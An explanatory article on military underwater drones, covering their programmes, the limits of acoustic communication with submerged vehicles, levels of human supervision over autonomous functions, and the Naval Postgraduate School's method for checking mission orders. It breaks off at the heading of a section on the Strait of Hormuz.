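# Military underwater drones and the safety of human-machine teams in combat

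## Military underwater vehicles and their uses

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV), or underwater drone, is a submersible that runs with no one aboard and no control cable. Navies use UUVs to hunt mines, survey the seabed and gather intelligence, and a few navies have begun to arm them. The smallest are torpedo-shaped and can be lifted over the side of a boat by two people, while the largest are the size of a small submarine. All carry their own power and instructions. Sea water blocks radio, so people can communicate with a submerged vehicle only slowly and over a limited range. They usually use an acoustic modem, which sends data through water as sound.

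Engineers at the University of Washington built an early UUV in 1957 to study sound transmission and submarine wakes. Military work came much later. UUVs cleared mines at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade site on US government contracting. At about the same time, the U.S. Navy's *UUV Master Plan* ranked nine missions by priority. Intelligence gathering came first, mine countermeasures (finding, identifying and clearing sea mines) second and anti-submarine warfare third. Strike came last and is still the least mature.

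### Cabled vehicles, torpedoes and mines

A remotely operated vehicle also works underwater with no one aboard, but a cable connects it to a ship. The cable carries power and commands down and live video up, so a pilot can steer by sight. It also keeps the ship close to the work, which is dangerous in a minefield. A UUV can work farther from the ship, but its operators don't get live video.

A modern torpedo steers itself for part of its run, and some engineers count homing torpedoes as a kind of UUV. In practice, the two differ in purpose. A torpedo is a munition that makes one short run at a target and destroys itself, while a UUV carries sensors or cargo and its owners normally want it back. A sea mine mostly stays where someone put it and explodes when its sensor detects a passing ship. The U.S. Navy's fact file on a minesweeping surface drone lists magnetic mines, acoustic mines and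 mines that combine the two triggers. The drone tows a noise-maker and a magnetic cable to set them off harmlessly.

Some devices fit more than one of these categories. Barracuda, which Raytheon is developing for the U.S. Navy, is a 26-pound self-propelled explosive charge that travels to a suspected mine and blows up along with it. Seapower, the Navy League's magazine, describes it as tethered to a communications buoy, but the manufacturer's page, RTX's *Barracuda Mine Neutralization System*, calls it untethered.

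The rules that apply to an underwater vehicle depend on its category. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, excludes mines and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover survey drones or seabed mines, even though a mine can sink a ship with nobody watching. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

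### Size classes

The U.S. Navy sorts UUVs by diameter, which largely determines what can launch them. Captain Pete Small, who then ran the Navy's uncrewed maritime programmes, gave the boundaries in *Unmanned Maritime Systems Update* (2019). Small vehicles are more than 3 and up to 10 inches across, and include the Mk 18 Mod 1 Swordfish, which hunts mines in shallow water. Medium vehicles are up to 21 inches across, the width of a standard torpedo tube, and include Razorback, which submarines launch. Large vehicles, such as the Snakehead prototype, are up to 84 inches across. Extra-large vehicles, such as Boeing's Orca, are wider still.

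Endurance also depends on size. Marine Technology Magazine (2021) explained that missions last hours for the small classes and weeks or months for the extra-large class. The article quoted Small as saying that the extra-large vehicle is the only one the Navy explicitly intended to launch only from a pier, while the smaller classes must be launched from a ship, submarine or helicopter, or by hand. He added that the Navy did not want to imply that uncrewed vehicles would replace crewed submarines.

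Other navies define the size classes differently. Britain's Excalibur is two metres (about 79 inches) across, which the US Navy would class as large, but the Royal Navy officially classes it as extra-large. The term extra-large UUV (XLUUV) is best understood loosely, as a vehicle the size of a small submarine that navies build for long voyages and big payloads.

### How a vehicle carries out its plan

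Underwater vehicles sense mainly with sound. Light fades within a few metres in a murky harbour, so cameras are useful there only for a final close look. To search, many vehicles use side-scan sonar, which sends pulses out to either side and builds an image of the seabed strip by strip as the vehicle moves. A mine on a flat bottom shows up as a bright echo with a dark acoustic shadow behind it. A rock of the right shape looks the same, which is much of the reason mine hunting is difficult.

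The search is slow. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres a second (about three knots) with a sonar strip 100 metres wide covers a little over half a square kilometre in an hour. It would need more than 18 hours to search ten square kilometres of port approach, even if none of its strips overlapped.

Satellite navigation doesn't work underwater because seawater absorbs radio signals. A vehicle therefore takes a position at the surface, dives, and then calculates where it is from its own motion. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure turns and changes of speed. A Doppler log bounces sound off the seabed and uses the shift in pitch to measure the vehicle's speed over the ground. The software adds up these measurements, so their errors accumulate. A heading error of one degree puts the vehicle about 17 metres off its track for each kilometre it travels. After 20 kilometres on a straight course, it would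 be about 350 metres from its calculated position. It can correct this by surfacing, which risks detection, or by listening for acoustic beacons at known positions.

The mission plan is a file that the crew load before launch. It lists waypoints, a depth or height above the seabed for each leg, speeds, times for switching sensors on and off, and possible faults with the response to each, for instance "if the battery falls below this level, go to the recovery point". Once released, the vehicle estimates its position, compares it with the plan, adjusts its fins and motor, and checks for faults many times a second. A vehicle that does only this is following a script. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its actions within set limits without a person's input at that moment, and vehicles have it to different degrees. One vehicle may steer around an obstacle and return to its track. A more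 capable one may break off its search pattern to take a second look at an interesting echo.

Power limits how far these vehicles can travel underwater. Orca is diesel-electric, and a diesel engine needs air, so it cannot recharge its batteries at depth. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* that Dive-XL, a rival made by the American defence company Anduril, is all-electric and does not need to surface. Anduril says its range is more than 2,000 nautical miles. The Pentagon's competition for such a vehicle asked for 1,000, according to ExecutiveGov, and this is the safer figure to use until the Navy publishes a measured range.

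### What navies use them for

Mine hunting is the longest-established use of military underwater drones. According to ExecutiveGov, the U.S. fleet has received more than 90 vehicles since 2012 from the Mk 18 family, which is based on the REMUS research vehicles. Knifefish, a medium vehicle from General Dynamics, looks for mines that are buried or in heavy clutter, where ordinary sonar works poorly. The Mk 19, which can hover, searches ships' hulls and harbour floors for limpet mines, a job that divers would otherwise do. In April 2026, U.S. Central Command said underwater drones would help clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

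Seabed surveys use much the same vehicles and the same sonar. Protecting cables and pipelines also depends on these surveys, because a navy needs an earlier chart of the seabed to notice that something has changed. *Obstacles remain regarding broader use of UUVs by U.S. military* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) lists cable surveillance and harbour security among current UUV missions. Governments now feature cable protection prominently in their announcements, often alongside the term "seabed warfare", which covers interfering with another country's installations as well as guarding one's own.

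Small underwater vehicles can gather intelligence in places where a submarine commander would rather not go. Razorback operates from a submarine, mapping the seabed and gathering intelligence. Britain wants the same ability. The Royal Navy (2025) announced that a submarine in the Mediterranean had launched UUVs through a torpedo tube and recovered them in a trial called Project Scylla. Recovery is harder than launch because the vehicle has to find a moving submarine and get back inside it. Scott, in *UK sets IOC goal for submarine AUV launch and recovery capability*, reported that the defence ministry expects a first usable version in the 2026–27 financial year.

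Using underwater drones to track submarines is further off. Small's 2019 chart placed anti-submarine warfare with the larger vehicles, as part of a vision for the force, and the best-known American drones for the task, Sea Hunter and Seahawk, sail on the surface. Underwater drones are limited by speed and communication. A battery-driven vehicle moving at a few knots cannot keep up with a submarine that speeds away, so it is better suited to waiting and listening at a chokepoint. It would still need a way to report what it heard.

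Mine laying suits a large UUV better because it requires a payload bay and accurate navigation but no two-way communication. Orca has a 34-foot payload bay, and ExecutiveGov lists covert mine laying among its roles. Australia's Ghost Shark, which Anduril builds, can carry up to 12 mines, according to N1's *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne*, a Croatian report that relays information from Euronews and the Australian broadcaster ABC.

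Direct attack is the newest role. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, described a second Ghost Shark load, a swarm of Altius-600 loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle until they have a target. According to N1, each can carry four kilograms of explosive, enough to damage a radar or a small boat but hardly enough to sink a warship. TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel* reported that Excalibur launched a heavyweight torpedo in a Scottish test range in September 2026. Since 2025, an underwater drone has also reportedly attacked a submarine in port. News coverage tends to mix attacks by underwater drones with those by surface craft. For example, the three Corsair drones that US forces sent against the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas in July 2026 ran on the surface, where radio works.

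### The main programmes in late 2026

Official statements often do not distinguish between vehicles that have been announced, vehicles that have been delivered and vehicles that a fleet relies on. The table shows the status of the best-known programmes.

| Programme | Size | Role | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMUS family (US) | From a two-person load to 3.8 m long | Mine hunting, survey, reconnaissance | In service | ExecutiveGov; Camargos Pereira |
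| Dive-LD (US) | Smaller than Dive-XL | Several missions | First vehicle delivered to a U.S. Navy squadron | ExecutiveGov |
| Orca (US) | 26 m, 85 tons | Reconnaissance, mine laying, seabed warfare, later strike support | On trial; purchases planned | ExecutiveGov |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | Extra-large | Intelligence, mine laying, strike | Deliveries under way; payloads in testing | N1; ministers' release |
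| Excalibur (UK) | 12 m, 19 tonnes | Test bed | On trial | Royal Navy |
| China's XLUUVs | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Shown in public; service status unclear | Press reports |
| Poseidon (Russia) | Unconfirmed | Nuclear attack | In development; Russian claims hard to check | Press reports |

After years of delay, the U.S. Navy is moving from testing Orca to buying it. The Navy accepted a first test vehicle in December 2023, and its May 2026 shipbuilding plan provides for two vehicles in fiscal year 2027 and 16 through fiscal year 2031. Those figures come from ExecutiveGov, which was relaying Defense News and promoting a conference at the time. Congress can change the plan in any year's budget.

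Ghost Shark has progressed faster. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced a five-year contract, part of a A$1.7 billion investment, for a vehicle to carry out "intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike operations". According to N1, the first vehicle was delivered in January 2026 and the navy expects dozens. The ministers' statement of October 2026, reprinted in Luck's *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), says the vehicles are reaching the navy "at an increasing rate". It also refers to the "development and integration" of mines, supply caches and aircraft, so the vehicles are arriving before their armament is proven.

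Excalibur remains a demonstrator despite its torpedo launch. When the Royal Navy named the vessel in 2025, it said Excalibur "will not perform operational duties". Britain was still developing its requirements for the intended successor in late November 2026, according to Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* Dive-XL is also in an extended demonstration. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has a joint project for UUV payloads, including ones for strike and submarine hunting. UKPOL's *AUKUS Partners Announce New Underwater Drone Project* gives 2027 as the earliest date for the project's first products.

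Much less public information is available about China and Russia. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, mentioned that China had shown several oversized underwater vehicles while preparing for a military parade in Beijing, and that observers compared them with Poseidon, Russia's nuclear torpedo. A vehicle on a parade trailer may be a working weapon, a prototype or an empty shell, and it is not possible to tell which from photographs.

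### One mine hunt and three kinds of supervision

Almost every vehicle in the table has been described as "autonomous" somewhere. The label means little without an account of which parts of the job the vehicle does alone. Mine hunting is a good example because it has distinct steps.

Suppose a navy suspects mines in the approach to a port. Staff divide the water into lanes and program a survey vehicle to follow them. It works out of contact for some hours, then returns with its recordings. Automatic target recognition, software that labels objects in sensor data, marks forty shapes as mine-like. An analyst reviews the images, dismisses most as rocks and oil drums, and keeps three. The navy then sends a neutraliser such as Barracuda to each one. The neutraliser travels to the reported position and points its sonar and camera at the object. A remote operator studies the picture and decides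 whether to set off the charge.

At that last step the human is in the loop, which means that a person must approve each action before it happens. If the neutraliser instead sent its picture with a countdown and exploded after sixty seconds unless the operator forbade it, the human would be on the loop, able to watch and stop the machine but not needed for it to proceed. This arrangement depends heavily on the acoustic link. If a message is lost during the countdown, the neutraliser may explode unsupervised, unless its designers made it hold fire whenever it loses contact.

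A neutraliser can also operate without a link to its crew. The crew give it an area, a description of a mine and a time limit, then release it to destroy anything that fits them. The human is out of the loop and can influence the weapon only through these instructions. This makes it an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

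The hardware could be identical in all three versions. Two people on the Barracuda programme told Warrior Maven, a small defence news site, that the technology for complete autonomy already exists, but that current doctrine requires a human to decide whether to explode a mine. Seapower reported that the operator is there "for now". Both reports rely on people with a product to present, so they are weak evidence that full autonomy would work well. They are better evidence that the operator's role depends on policy, which a navy can change without building a new vehicle. Captain Danielle George (2020), presenting the Navy's mine warfare programmes, called Barracuda "semi-autonomous", which fits a device that navigates to the mine on its own but needs human permission to explode it.

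The survey vehicle in the example steered itself for hours without human contact, and few people would object, since the worst likely outcome is a lost vehicle or a missed mine. The neutraliser also steered itself, but a person fully controlled its one irreversible act. Autonomy therefore applies to individual functions (steering, searching, classifying, attacking) and only loosely to whole vehicles. American policy is consistent with this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official explanation that the "appropriate" level of human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". It also notes that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon, because broader decisions about when, where and why to use it can be enough.

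When a Ghost Shark lays a minefield, officers choose the place and the vehicle steers itself there. The most consequential function, selecting which ship to sink, is left to the simplest component, a magnetic or acoustic trigger that may go off weeks later. It is less clear who would choose the target for the loitering munitions, because Australian officials have been "furtive", in Arthur's word, about how they will use the vehicle.

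An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have, and that attention should go to the person who authorises force before launch. This approach suits underwater vehicles fairly well, since a commander who sends out an XLUUV may have no later chance to intervene. But authority given in advance covers only what the commander foresaw. If a fishing boat or a neutral submarine enters the area days later, the original instructions may not address it, whereas a person in contact with the vehicle could call off the attack.

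A navy that uses these vehicles runs a human-machine team, in which people and machines divide a task and depend on each other's work. Captain James Clark, who commands a task force in US naval special warfare, told a conference in May 2026 that the human will tell the machine what to do and how, and that operators must learn to trust the systems they use. Camargos Pereira, who reported his remarks, presents trust as an obstacle to wider use. But trust helps only when the machine is reliable, and an operator who trusts a bad classifier is worse off than one who checks its output.

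Testing should first establish whether the machine reaches the right place, finds what is there, and comes back, in real water and over many missions. It should then establish whether the person catches the machine's errors. The analyst who overruled the software on 37 of the 40 shapes did not accept everything it marked. But if one of the remaining three looked like a rock in the image, and the analyst kept it only because the software had marked it, that was automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The remaining question is which decisions a navy may hand over to a machine. Performance figures are relevant to that question but cannot settle it, because people could still disagree about whether a vehicle that identifies targets very accurately should be allowed to attack them on its own.

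## How operators control vehicles they can rarely contact

How closely a crew can supervise a submerged vehicle depends mostly on how much information they can get through the water. Radio can carry plenty, but not far through sea water. The salty water conducts electricity, so a radio wave drives small currents in it that turn the wave's energy into heat, and the loss grows with frequency. In typical sea water, a signal drops to a little over a third of its strength every 2.5 metres at 10 kilohertz and every 25 centimetres at one megahertz. Underwater radio links therefore need high transmission power and large antennas, according to the survey *Underwater Acoustic Wireless Sensor Networks*, and a small vehicle has room for neither. A comparison in *Towards Real-Time Interpolation for Enhanced AUV Deep Sea Mapping* (2025) gives a 10-megabit radio link a range of one metre.

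Light works better at short range. *A First Implementation of Underwater Communications in Raw Water* cites a commercial optical modem that sends up to 500 megabits a second over distances of up to 150 metres, ample for live video. But the two modems have to point at each other, and murky water shortens the range. Sound is the practical choice beyond about a hundred metres.

### What an acoustic modem can carry

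Water absorbs little sound. The loss is about one decibel per kilometre, according to *Communication System Based on Magnetic Coils for Underwater Vehicles*, which leaves roughly 80 per cent of the energy after each kilometre, though spreading weakens the signal further. Absorption rises steeply with frequency, so designers trade range against data rate. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives figures for three frequency bands. Between 1 and 10 kilohertz, a signal can travel tens or even hundreds of kilometres but carries only tens to hundreds of bits a second. Between 10 and 100 kilohertz, it carries kilobits a second over a few kilometres. Above 100 kilohertz, it can carry hundreds of kilobits a second, but over a few hundred metres at most.

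*An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) describes a modem, used in lake and coastal trials, that sends 1,000 bits a second with a maximum stable range of 5,500 metres. Its packets hold up to 200 bytes, and the preamble, a burst of sound that lets the receiver lock on, adds a delay of 0.3 seconds. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) send 100 bits a second and need about five seconds between transmissions. One commercial series sends 80 to 15,360 bits a second at two to six kilometres, depending on the settings. So 1,000 bits a second is a fair working figure, though a crew might get a tenth of that or fifteen times as much.

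Sound also travels slowly, at about 1,500 metres a second in sea water. A message takes 3.7 seconds to cross 5,500 metres, and a message and its reply take more than seven seconds.

A crew also cannot count on getting the nominal range. According to *Review of Underwater Sensing Technologies and Applications*, temperature and pressure change the speed of sound, echoes interfere with the signal, and waves, animals and boats add noise. Because sound bends where its speed changes, a vehicle can be close to its ship and still be in water the signal doesn't reach. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a test of one remedy off La Spezia, Italy, in November 2025. A lead vehicle measured how the speed of sound varied with depth and calculated the best depth for communicating with a second vehicle. The sea was fairly calm, and a research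 ship and an inflatable boat monitored the vehicles throughout, so the trial shows how the method works but is weaker evidence of how it would perform on a winter patrol.

Using the modem is also risky in wartime because anyone nearby with a hydrophone can hear it. Encryption hides the message, but a listener with several hydrophones can still work out where the sound came from.

### One sonar image at 1,000 bits a second

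A UUV waiting beside a shipping lane might record a 200-by-200-pixel sonar image of a passing ship. At eight bits per pixel, the image contains 320,000 bits. Sending it at 1,000 bits per second takes 320 seconds, during which a ship moving at 15 knots covers about 2.5 kilometres. If the image is sent in 200 packets, each with a 0.3-second preamble, the preambles add another minute. At 100 bits per second, the image would take 53 minutes to send, and the ship would be about 25 kilometres away.

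The vehicle can send less than the table shows, because the table leaves out preambles and the travel time of the sound, and it assumes that the software can shrink the image twentyfold.

| What the vehicle sends | Bits | Sending time | Ship's movement | What the operator can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 320,000 | 320 s | 2.5 km | Shape, shadow and surroundings |
| Whole image, compressed 20 to 1 | 16,000 | 16 s | 120 m | Rough shape and surroundings |
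| A 50 by 50 pixel crop | 20,000 | 20 s | 150 m | The object in detail, with little around it |
| A 20-byte label | 160 | 0.16 s | About 1 m | The software's conclusion |

Compression removes fine detail first, and in sonar that may include the edge of a shadow, which is sometimes all that distinguishes a mine from a rock. A crop keeps that edge, but the software chooses the area, so the operator won't see a second vessel alongside or a dozen similar rocks nearby. A label ("warship, 92 per cent") shows the operator nothing of the object, and the percentage comes from the same software whose judgment is in question. In the mine hunt described earlier, the analyst could dismiss 37 of 40 marked shapes because the vehicle had returned with its recordings, whereas labels alone would have given no grounds for dismissing any.

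A sensible design would send the label first, then a crop if the operator asks for one. Over 5,500 metres, the label takes about four seconds to arrive, the request another four, the crop nearly 28, and the operator's decision four more. That comes to 40 seconds plus thinking time, during which the ship moves about 300 metres. A person can therefore stay in the loop against a slow target if the link holds and a receiver is within a few kilometres, though the second condition is often harder to meet.

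### Surfacing, cables and relays

A vehicle can surface to use satellite radio, but it then gives up stealth, which is most of the reason for being underwater. Submersibles "quickly lose their stealthy advantage" at the surface, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles*.

Cables carry far more data than sound does, but they limit range. Torpedoes have used them for decades. The Mk 48 that Excalibur fired in September 2026 can home on sound or follow commands sent down a wire, according to The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026). On a crewed submarine, an operator aboard can send those commands. Excalibur has no one aboard, so any human correction would have to reach Excalibur before it could go down the wire to the torpedo.

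Relays shorten the distance that sound has to cover. In the La Spezia trial, the operator sat in the ship's laboratory with a Wi-Fi link to a surface buoy, whose modem handled the acoustic link. Britain's defence innovation agency has chosen a less conspicuous receiver, a four-foot sail-powered boat called C-Star, to form a network that listens for signals from Excalibur. A 12-metre uncrewed boat would carry the C-Stars to the area and launch them. Matthew Ratsey, whose company makes the larger boat, said the C-Stars "can listen passively and provide assurance without compromising the mission". Receivers that only listen don't reveal themselves, but they can't pass on an order to stop, and Excalibur still has to make a noise for them to hear.

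The U.S. Navy wants a two-way network that both submarines and UUVs would use. Its project, the Networked Expeditionary Routing and Exchange for Undersea Systems (NEREUS), will add routing to acoustic equipment that the fleet already has, so that messages can go beyond "simple point-to-point links", according to the Navy notice quoted in Shephard's *US Navy to develop an undersea networking capability to support UUV operations*. Relaying messages extends their range but delays them. If relays are five kilometres apart and each receives a full 200-byte packet before sending it on at 1,000 bits a second, each hop takes about 5.2 seconds and three hops take nearly 16. Relays that share the same water must also take turns, because two signals arriving together can garble each other.

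### Mother ships, submarines and shore teams

The simplest partner is a mother ship, which launches the vehicle, stays within acoustic range and picks it up again. With the 5,500-metre modem, the ship must stay within three nautical miles, so its crew share much of the danger that the vehicle was supposed to spare them. An uncrewed boat can take the ship's place. The University of Plymouth's *The Plymouth Breakwater* describes a demonstration on the English coast in which a surface drone tracked and controlled a small underwater vehicle while other vehicles navigated by acoustic nodes on the seabed.

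Submarines can carry a UUV close to a defended coast undetected. The USS *Delaware*, an American attack submarine, launched and recovered a REMUS 600 vehicle through a torpedo tube while deployed in the US European Command's area. The vehicle, which the Navy calls Yellow Moray, ran a pre-programmed mission in three sorties of about 6 to 10 hours each, according to *USS Delaware Completes First Yellow Moray UUV Operations*, a release from DVIDS, the US military's media service. On a pre-programmed mission, the crew makes its decisions before launch, and a crew trying to keep its submarine hidden has good reason not to contact the vehicle afterwards.

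The first attempts to recover the vehicle took place in a Norwegian fjord in February, according to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military blog that appears to reprint the Navy's release. The vehicle repeatedly failed to get back into the tube, and after a surface vessel picked it up, technicians found damage to a critical part. The Navy said that the three later sorties validated the system's reliability, but three successes in three attempts are too few to establish that. At a 95 per cent confidence level, they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, even without counting the failures in the fjord.

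Baird Maritime's *US DoD unit selects technology for submarine-launched drones* dates the *Delaware* sorties to June 2025 and reports that HII, the vehicle's manufacturer, has since won a Pentagon contract for a launch and recovery system. In July 2025 a newer HII vehicle steered itself into a mock-up of a torpedo tube in Seneca Lake, New York. Docking is easier in a lake than in the open sea. *L3Harris for the launch and recovery of drones from SSN torpedo tubes* (Molinelli, 2026) reports that the *Delaware* first tested a rival system from the American company L3Harris in 2023.

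Britain's Project Scylla uses the L3Harris system. Janes, the defence publisher, identified the submarine in the Mediterranean trial as HMS *Astute* and the vehicle as an Iver4 900, and dated the trial to May 2025. The first round of sea tests, in December 2024, used an Astute-class submarine that Janes could not identify. The Royal Navy lists underwater communications among the intended missions, so these vehicles may one day serve as relays themselves.

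Control from shore covers the greatest distances. In July 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre, staff in Australia controlled Excalibur in British waters from an operating centre more than 10,000 miles from the vehicle's home port of Plymouth. Royal Navy (2025) described this as a successful test of communication with the vehicle "while submerged". The Australian Department of Defence (2025) claimed less, saying that Australia had shown it could transfer control of the mission back to Britain from Jervis Bay. Such a handover is useful, but it does not necessarily mean that anyone in Australia changed what Excalibur was doing.

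Neither government named the communications link, and more than a year later The Maritime Executive still found it unclear what technology had carried the commands. No acoustic modem reaches halfway round the world, so the orders must have gone most of the way by satellite or ordinary telecommunications cable. They then reached Excalibur either as sound from a nearby ship, buoy or seabed node, or as a radio signal to an antenna at the surface. The phrase "while submerged" suggests sound, but a submerged vehicle can also trail a floating antenna. During the same exercise, the AUKUS partners and Japan used acoustic signals to give an underwater vehicle its tasks, but the Royal Navy described that work as separate.

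The 10,000-mile distance mattered little, because a satellite link adds a second or so of delay at most. The staff in Australia could see and change only what the connection through the last few kilometres of water allowed, and the two governments published nothing about that connection.

### When the controlling ship goes silent

In October 2026 an American carrier strike group deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel, a first for the U.S. Navy. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asked what would happen to such vessels if the enemy sank the ship controlling them. The problem is worse for uncrewed underwater vehicles because they are normally out of contact. An underwater vehicle cannot tell whether its ship has sunk, moved away, stopped transmitting to avoid detection, or ended up on the other side of a warm layer of water.

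Another ship could take over, but it would need compatible control software, the right encryption keys, a good idea of the vehicle's whereabouts and a position within acoustic range. The AUKUS partners have made progress on the software. They controlled one another's uncrewed systems remotely in October 2024, before the Excalibur handover. In both cases the control centres were working normally. If the controlling ship sinks, it can't hand over anything, so its successor must already have a copy of the mission plan, and the vehicle must already carry orders that name the successor.

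### Orders written before launch

Since crews can't count on reaching the vehicle, they have to make the likely decisions in advance. Useful orders cover at least where the vehicle may go, how long its permission lasts, what it may do there, when it must contact the crew, and what it does if nobody answers.

Keeping an underwater vehicle inside its assigned area is hard because a small heading error can put it hundreds of metres off course while its log shows it on track. It could enter a neighbouring country's waters without recording that it had. Planners can set the area's boundary back from those waters by more than the expected error, or instruct the vehicle to stop work once its position estimate becomes too uncertain.

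More accurate clocks can reduce some of a submerged vehicle's navigation errors. Excalibur has carried an atomic clock called Tiqker to sea because ordinary clocks drift, according to the UK government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*. A vehicle can measure its distance from a beacon by timing how long a sound takes to arrive. With sound travelling at 1,500 metres a second, a clock error of a thousandth of a second puts the distance out by 1.5 metres, and an error of a full second puts it out by 1.5 kilometres. A better clock does not correct the gyroscopes, however, and the government gave no drift figures from the trial, so it is unknown how much longer the vehicle could stay submerged.

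Orders need a time limit because the information behind them goes out of date. An order to treat every vessel in a channel as hostile may be sound when given but disastrous if a ceasefire begins two days later. The vehicle might be allowed to search, record and follow but not attack. It might be told to contact its operators when it detects something that fits no listed category or when two of its sensors disagree. Each call can expose the vehicle, but restricting calls too tightly leaves the operators unaware of what it has found.

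What a vehicle should do when it loses contact depends on its mission. A survey vehicle can usually finish its lanes and go to the pick-up point, since the worst outcome is a wasted trip or a lost machine. If it returns to its mother ship, though, an enemy could follow it there. For an armed vehicle, the cautious default is to hold fire, but an opponent who knows this could prevent it from attacking by filling the water with noise. If its orders allowed it to attack when contact failed, the same noise would prevent a human from calling off the attack. Even with better modems, a navy has to choose in advance which of these failures it would rather risk.

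### Checking the orders: the Ethical Control method

The most detailed public method for writing and checking such orders comes from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes the method. Raytheon, where Wu worked, funded the work. The method is meant to give commanders confidence that distant vehicles will follow their orders and, in the words of the school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, "will not do what they are forbidden to do".

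Officers begin by writing the mission in a fixed vocabulary that both people and software can read, with terms such as "Search", "Patrol" and "MarkTarget" whose definitions are close to ordinary naval usage. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) gives a sample mission. The vehicle searches area A and, if the search succeeds, samples the water there before searching area B. If the search of A fails, it goes straight to B. Whatever happens in B, it heads for a rendezvous in area C and then for the recovery position. If the sampling fails, it skips the remaining tasks and goes to the recovery position. If it can't get there, it aborts. Every task has one next step for success and one for failure, so an officer can trace each path. The sample lacks a time limit and a rule for lost contact, both of which a real order would need.

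Officers add constraints to the tasks, such as places to avoid or actions that need permission. Brutzman expects these constraints to come from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, as they do for human crews. He judges the resulting mission by whether a commanding officer can review it and say "yes I understand and approve". If the officer can't, he argues, the orders probably need more work anyway.

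Software then checks the logic. It compares the orders with formal rules about what a mission is, written in description logic, a mathematical language for categories and the relations between them. One rule reads:

Mission ⊑ ∀startsWith.Goal ⊓ =1 startsWith.Goal

A mission must start with exactly one goal and nothing else. Other rules require that a mission include at least one goal and that only vehicles may perform missions. These checks are meant to find contradictions that a tired officer might miss, such as an order to attack in an area where a constraint forbids force.

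Orders that pass go into a simulator, where staff can watch the mission. Brutzman and colleagues chose four scenarios of rising difficulty: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, fighting off pirates, and responding to a hospital ship that appears to be transmitting like a warship because an enemy has planted a decoy. From these they derived four levels of qualification for vehicles, much as sailors qualify for their duties. The levels range from lifesaving under close human direction to lethal force against an enemy who uses deception. At the highest level, a person must confirm the vehicle's identification of the target and authorise the attack.

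The method also protects the messages. Software compresses each one, adds a digital signature and encrypts it, so that the vehicle can reject forged orders. The signature takes up scarce space, since a common type is 64 bytes long, about a third of a 200-byte packet.

Together these steps can establish before launch that the orders are complete by the method's own rules, do not contradict themselves and come from the right commander, and that a simulated vehicle carries them out as intended. They do not establish whether a real vehicle can do so. Two of the rules in Brutzman's list are marked "Cannot be expressed in DL" (description logic). One says that a vehicle must be able to recognise every constraint on its mission, and the other that it must be capable of every task. Engineers have to establish both by testing the vehicle in the water. The vocabulary lists "attack", the term with the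 gravest consequences, as only partly defined.

Brutzman and colleagues conclude that human control over long distances, and despite deception, "is now possible". In September 2020, Brutzman said that the simulator had recently been restored, that debugging had just begun, and that automated tests of individual missions were still in progress. The process for qualifying vehicles was a recommendation. Their conclusion is better read as a claim about a design than about working vehicles.

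The most serious limit of logical checking is that it cannot test whether the labels it receives are true. Suppose the orders forbid any attack on the hospital ship, but the decoy leads the vehicle's software to label it a warship. The software then does not apply the prohibition, the vehicle attacks, and its log records that it obeyed every rule. Brutzman accepts machine learning for classifying noisy sensor data, if people apply it carefully, but rejects it for following the rules of engagement. This keeps the rules readable, but applying them correctly still depends on the classifier.

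This is why the highest level of qualification requires a person to confirm the label before an attack. The safeguard works only if that person knows something the vehicle doesn't. An officer who receives only "warship, transmitting" over a slow link has the same false evidence as the software and may well confirm the label. An officer on shore who also has the hospital ship's announced position can catch the mistake from the report alone, because the coordinates match. But the vehicle needs a relay or an antenna at the surface to send the question and receive the answer. If neither is available, these rules require it to let the target go.

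## The record in war and in confrontations at sea

Navies at war have used underwater drones mostly to hunt mines. Orders written before launch are mostly adequate for that work, because the vehicle only searches and people deal with what it finds. Attacks by underwater drones are much rarer, and the governments behind them have good reason to keep the details secret.

### Umm Qasr, 2003

In March 2003, American REMUS vehicles searched the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr and the waterway leading to it with side-scan sonar. Divers and trained dolphins did the most dangerous part, checking the suspicious objects, so accounts that say drones cleared the port are using shorthand. A British supply ship, *Sir Galahad*, docked with aid on 28 March. The ship's safe arrival strongly suggests that the channel was usable that day, but it is weak evidence of how many mines the sonar might have missed.

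Robert Harward, a retired vice-admiral who served in the SEALs, the U.S. Navy's special forces, later compared this operation with the one in the Strait of Hormuz. According to OKdiario's *Confirmado* (2026), a Spanish report, he told the television channel NewsNation that American forces worked by day at Umm Qasr because no drones threatened them from the air. In Hormuz they worked mostly at night.

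### Clearing the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

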